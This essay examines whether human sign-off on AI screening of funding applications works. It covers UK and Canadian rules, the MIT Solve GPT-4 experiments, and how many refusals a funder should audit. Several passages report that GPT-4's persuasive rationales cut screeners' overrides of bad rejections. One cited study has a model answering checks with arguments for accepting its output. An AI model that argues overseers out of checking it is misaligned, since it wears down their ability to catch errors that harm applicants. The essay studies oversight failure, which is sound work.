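The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. According to its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved must consider the relevant information, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. They must do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and helping to design the system does not count as involvement.

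The ICO found that many employers failed this test when they used AI to recruit staff. In a case study in its *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager studies the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though the manager made them. Funder B would have the same problem with the 100 applications its experts never read.

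The British test has an advantage over SCHUFA's for a refused applicant. To show under SCHUFA that a funder draws strongly on a score, the applicant needs figures for many other people, which only the funder has. The British test depends mainly on what somebody did with one application. The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of this, and a regulator could ask to see it.

CRANE ran its call after the new rules took effect, and nobody read the proposals that its tool rejected. If the rejections were significant decisions about the lead applicants and used their personal data, CRANE had to give those applicants a way to contest the result, but its call document did not describe one. CRANE could argue that grants of up to £50,000 for short projects were too small to affect a researcher's career significantly. It later promised to review every application, which is much of what the law would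 have required.

With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that define which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. The regulations could require someone to read every rejected application in full, or they could accept a quick look at a dashboard.

### Canada's rule on partial automation

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making can apply even when a decision is not solely automated. It covers federal departments that use a system to "fully or partially automate an administrative decision", according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). All three invented funders could be covered if they were federal departments, although C might argue that putting applications in order does not automate any part of the decision.

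The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. The three main federal research councils belong to the categories it lists, so it probably applies to at least some research grants. Its impact assessment rules also cover organisations' economic interests, which Article 22 does not protect.

Before using a system, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them, and the answers determine how strict the other requirements are. The department must also give notice before decisions, ensure quality and give people a way to challenge the result.

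The directive makes one official responsible for this work, either the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme or another senior official whom the head of the department names (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Text changes to the Directive*, 2024). Like Britain's Senior Managers regime for financial firms, the directive assigns responsibility before anyone has been refused.

The directive is weaker on enforcement. It is an internal government policy, so an applicant asking a court to overturn a refusal would normally have to rely on the general law on fair administrative decisions. It also does not bind provincial governments or private foundations, so a foundation could use a triage tool without the assessment that the directive would require a Canadian research council to complete before using it.

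## Experiments on whether people who sign off correct the model

Human sign-off is the safeguard that funders and lawmakers most often propose. It protects an applicant only if the person signing is able and willing to disagree with the model. That person needs authority to change the result, time to read the application, information beyond the model's output, and a reason to make the effort. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, had doubts about the cancellations but no power to act on them.

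The person must also disagree in the right cases. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 100 applications, five of which are good. An officer who overturned 30 of the recommendations at random would, on average, save one or two of the good applications and send 28 or 29 weak ones to review. An officer who overturned only eight, but saved four of the good applications, would do far better despite appearing to defer more to the model.

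### A test on real funding applications

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funds and supports social entrepreneurs. It receives thousands of applications a year and rejects about half at a first screening. In 2024, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at this stage, using 48 of the 531 submissions to a health equity competition (*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 2025).

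Of the 228 screeners recruited, 72 had ties to Solve, mostly as staff or judges, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4 on each of Solve's five criteria, or the same recommendations with GPT-4's written reasons. About 21 people judged each submission in each condition.

Solve's screeners regard three of the criteria as factual: whether the project has a prototype, addresses the competition's question and uses technology. They regard whether the application is complete and understandable, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time, as matters of opinion. GPT-4 estimated how likely a submission was to meet each criterion, and the researchers set the pass mark at 75%, which they call somewhat arbitrary. At that mark, GPT-4 recommended passing 20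 submissions and rejecting 28.

The set-up resembled a hurried sign-off more than a careful review. Screeners had a two-and-a-half-minute timer for each submission. They received a flat payment or course credit, so they gained nothing by being right. Everyone could open an AI-written summary of the submission, so even the screeners without recommendations had some AI help available.

Screeners who saw no recommendation agreed with GPT-4's verdict 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% among those who saw the recommendation and 75% among those who also saw reasons. The effect on some of the rejections was larger than these overall figures show.

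| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed by screeners with no recommendation | With the recommendation only | With written reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Reject on a matter of opinion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

The reasons made little difference when screeners could check GPT-4's output against a fact in the application. When they had to judge whether a submission was good enough, the reasons led more of them to reject it. Funding decisions depend heavily on this second kind of judgement.

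### Better decisions, fewer corrections

People may agree more with a model because they are learning from it or because they have stopped thinking, so the researchers also had outside experts rate the submissions. In a later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), they report that screeners with either kind of AI help chose better than those without, but that adding written reasons to the recommendation brought no further improvement. The earlier version had found an advantage only for the recommendation without reasons, and according to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the latest version does too. Only the recommendation without reasons has therefore shown a benefit in every version of the analysis.

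The most important result for refused applicants concerns submissions that GPT-4 recommended rejecting but the experts rated highly. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reports in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it about 80% of the time in these cases, compared with 40% for those who also saw reasons. The reasons halved the corrections that sign-off is supposed to produce. The exact percentages rest on few projects, because GPT-4 rejected only 28 submissions and the experts can have rated only some of those highly, although many people judged each project.

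A language model writes a justification the way it writes anything else, by producing plausible text, so GPT-4's reasons were not an account of how it had reached its verdict. The latest version of the study, as quoted by Wright, concludes that such text leads people to override the model less by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

Data on mouse clicks fit this explanation but don't prove it. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds and gave reasons, screeners who clicked more while examining the submission were more likely to overrule the recommendation. Looking harder may have helped them find mistakes, or people who already disagreed may have looked harder for evidence. The data can't separate these explanations because the experiment did not assign anyone to click more.

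### Experienced and new screeners

Experience offered only limited protection against the model's influence. Lane and colleagues found that GPT-4's recommendations to reject swayed people with ties to Solve about as much as they swayed the students. The groups differed only when GPT-4 recommended a pass and gave reasons, which influenced mainly the students. The researchers counted anyone affiliated with Solve as an expert, including financial sponsors, so they may have missed a difference between skilled and unskilled screeners.

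Solve's own accounts emphasise reviewers' experience more. Wagh and Hanna write in *The Future of Grant-Making* that newer reviewers made more consistent decisions with AI, while experienced ones used it selectively. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* adds that novices benefited most, which narrowed the gap between them and experienced reviewers. Both findings are compatible with the experimental result, because experienced reviewers can gain less from competent advice than novices do and still be persuaded by a well-written argument to reject a good project. A funder that uses AI to replace experienced reviewers with cheaper new ones would gain consistency but have fewer people likely to recognise when the model had misjudged an unusual project.

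### What Solve did with the tool

Solve then used an AI tool in its own first round. It received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand, at about four minutes each. The tool halved that time. It estimates how likely each application is to pass and sorts them into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". Staff decide only the last group, where the model's estimate is uncertain, so nobody checks an application wrongly sorted into "Fail" before it is rejected.

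*Did AI Get It Right?* reports that MIT Solve later audited 80 of the tool's passes and fails to find such mistakes. Staff agreed with 70. In eight cases, the tool had passed an application that people would have failed, which only adds some reviewing time. In the other two, it had failed applications that people passed. On a second look, Solve decided that the tool had been right about one of them and wrong about the other, though reviewers thought the wrongly failed application would not have reached the semi-finals.

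That is a good result and an unusually candid report, but Solve does not say how many of the 80 were fails. If 40 were, one mistake among them would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 13%.

The audit also found that in 53% of cases where people and the tool agreed that an application should fail, people thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong. They judged 63% of its longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. Solve decided it was not ready to use these rationales as feedback. That caution is justified, because an applicant who receives a wrong reason may spend months fixing a part of the project that was sound.

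Staff rejected most of the "To Review" applications, from 59% in the economic prosperity category to 73% in health. Only 3% reached the semi-finals and under 1% became finalists or winners, so Solve is considering letting the tool reject more of them outright. But under 1% of 1,000 such applications could still mean nine finalists or winners, and Solve would need to compare that with the total number it selects before deciding that the loss was small. If staff know that the tool marked an application "To Review", they may also expect it to be weak.

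### Later experiments on AI advice

In other recent experiments, explanations were also an unreliable aid to oversight, though the results differ on how much harm they do. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes studies by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues. People caught a language model's mistakes 16.2% of the time when it explained its answers, and 37.5% of the time when it gave only an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. But in a revised version of the paper in August 2026, the researchers reported that the differences among the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance. They now conclude that "no single support strategy is universally effective."

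DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports research in *Nature Medicine* with primary care physicians and lay people, indicating that adding explanations to an AI recommendation might do more harm than good in some situations.

People do not always want to know how a model reached its result. In a lending experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants were more likely to override a model once they learned that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the model's predictions and avoided its explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that they did not want to learn something that would make them feel obliged to give up money. An officer whose manager counts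 only completed files has a similar reason to avoid a model's explanations.

Chan's explanations showed which characteristics the model had used, while GPT-4's reasons at Solve were arguments for its verdict. A funder that wants to help officers find mistakes should show them more explanations like Chan's. Questioning the model further is a poor substitute. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to check a model's answers and the model responded with arguments for accepting them.

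Sign-off may become a weaker check as models improve. In work that appears in Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check it. If each check takes ten minutes, an officer will find a mistake about every hour and forty minutes when one recommendation in ten is wrong, but only about every 33 hours when one in 200 is wrong. In the second case, the officer will probably stop looking before finding one.

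Evidence of this existed before language models became common. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI advice. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately. GPT-4 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a repeat of the Solve experiment with one of those models would probably find fewer bad recommendations, though the remaining ones might be harder to catch.

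### Green's case against relying on sign-off

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, most of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool on the grounds that an official will check it. When the tool does harm, attention shifts from the vendor and the policymakers to that official, who is then in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

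Green would move the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that case and approve or reject it through a democratic process.

This would have made a large difference at CRANE, which could hardly have justified rejecting half its applicants unread. The "la Caixa" Foundation came closer to Green's standard when it ran its models and checkers for a round without letting them reject anyone. The two checkers agreed to discard two projects that later won grants, and the foundation still considered the system good enough. Green's proposal is hard to apply here because someone has to decide how many such losses are acceptable. A parliamentary committee could do that for a public agency, but a private foundation has only its board.

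Approving a tool in advance also cannot correct an error in an individual file. A tool might pass every test and still reject a charity because somebody uploaded the wrong accounts. Green's argument is a convincing reason not to accept sign-off as the justification for a tool, but a less convincing reason to drop sign-off altogether, since people sometimes catch errors.

### When people caught the errors

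The best evidence that people correct a model's errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Unknown to them, a technical fault caused some scores to be miscalculated. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues compared the staff's decisions when the score was wrong with their decisions when it was correct. Staff were less likely to follow a score that misstated the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

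They could do this because they had other information. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary that the system had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with the child welfare service, but staff could see the correct history in the county's records. They had also heard what the caller said. Solve's screeners had the whole application too, but when GPT-4 classed a project as too weak, they had no record that could prove it wrong. Officers are therefore likely to be better at catching bad data than bad judgements, but only if they look at more than the model's summary.

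People may also correct a model for some applicants more than for others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They did not find that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. In their second experiment, with 904 participants, they found what they call selective adherence, meaning that people followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed.

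The effect did not appear in their third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the protection might fade as people forget the scandal.

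Selective adherence would be hard to spot in a funding office. An officer might question a low score for a famous university but accept the same score for a small college. Each decision could seem reasonable on its own, so someone would have to compare many decisions to see the pattern.

### Designs that could make sign-off real

Several of Solve's screeners suggested forming their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and Stanford Impact Labs did much the same by withholding its AI reports until reviewers had finished. This approach has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried interfaces that made 199 people think before accepting advice, for example by having them decide first or wait for the recommendation. These interfaces reduced overreliance compared with just showing an explanation, but people disliked the most effective ones. Judging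 first also means reading every application properly, which takes back most of the time that triage saves. A funder could still require it for a random fifth of applications and record how often officers change their minds after seeing the score.

Software might also determine when advice would help. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* reports that Buçinca and Krzysztof Gajos built a system that learned to vary the support it gave. People using it made more accurate decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. To train such a system, a funder would need many decisions with known correct answers, and few funders have them.

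Planted test cases deal more directly with the boredom that Bastani and Cachon worry about. A funder could take old applications that led to good projects, disguise them, and put them in the pile with a recommendation to reject and a plausible reason. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays. Of 20 such applications, an officer who corrects mistakes as often as Solve's screeners did without written reasons would reinstate about 16, and one who corrects them as often as the screeners did with reasons would reinstate about eight. Officers should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are. The pile should also include disguised applications that deserve rejection, or officers could pass by reinstating everything.

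Publishing overturn rates is the easiest option, because the funder already has the figures. A rate near zero over many cases is a strong warning sign. A higher rate is much harder to interpret, as the Solve experiment shows. Screeners overturned 40% of all GPT-4's recommendations to reject when they saw no reasons and 35% when they saw reasons. The overall rate changed little, but the rescue rate for the best projects fell by half. Overturn rates become more useful when the funder breaks them down by type of applicant, which could reveal selective adherence, and reports how the reinstated applications later fared.

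Someone has to read a sample of the final refusals to find out how many good applications the whole process still rejects, because none of these figures measures that.

### How many refusals to read

Suppose that 5% of a funder's refusals are false rejections. The chance that one randomly chosen refusal is sound is 0.95, and the chance that all of *n* refusals are sound is 0.95 to the power *n*. The funder wants this to be no more than 5%, so that it has at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake:

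0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

It must therefore read 59, assuming the reader recognises every false rejection. The people in the Solve experiment did not, and if readers miss some, the sample must be larger.

| False rejections that the reader recognises | Chance that a sampled refusal reveals one | Refusals to read |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 59 |
| 80% (Solve's screeners without written reasons) | 4% | 74 |
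| 40% (Solve's screeners with written reasons) | 2% | 149 |

Showing readers the model's reasons could thus double the work. The funder should hide the model's score and reasons from readers, and include some applications that passed so that readers do not expect every application to be weak.

Readers can also be too generous. When Solve's screeners did not know GPT-4's recommendation, they passed 62% of the submissions it rejected, and many of those were probably not strong projects. If one reader's approval counted as proof of a false rejection, almost any sample would seem to contain dozens of them. A fairer test would have two readers assess each application separately and count it as a false rejection only if both would have sent it to review.

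A sample of 59 refusals can reveal a problem but gives only a rough estimate of its size. If readers who make no errors find no mistaken refusals, the funder can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its refusals are mistaken. If they find one, the best estimate is 1.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 9%. Estimating a 5% rate to within two percentage points would take about 456 readings.

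Small programmes need to check fewer rejected proposals than large ones, but a larger share of them. The "la Caixa" Foundation rejected 76 proposals before peer review in 2025. If four of those were mistakes, it would have to read 40 of the 76 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A funder that rejects thousands, with a similar error rate, would need to read only about 59. If two readers each spent 20 minutes on every one of the 59, they would need about 40 hours in total. If they finish before the panel meets, any good application they find can still compete for the money.
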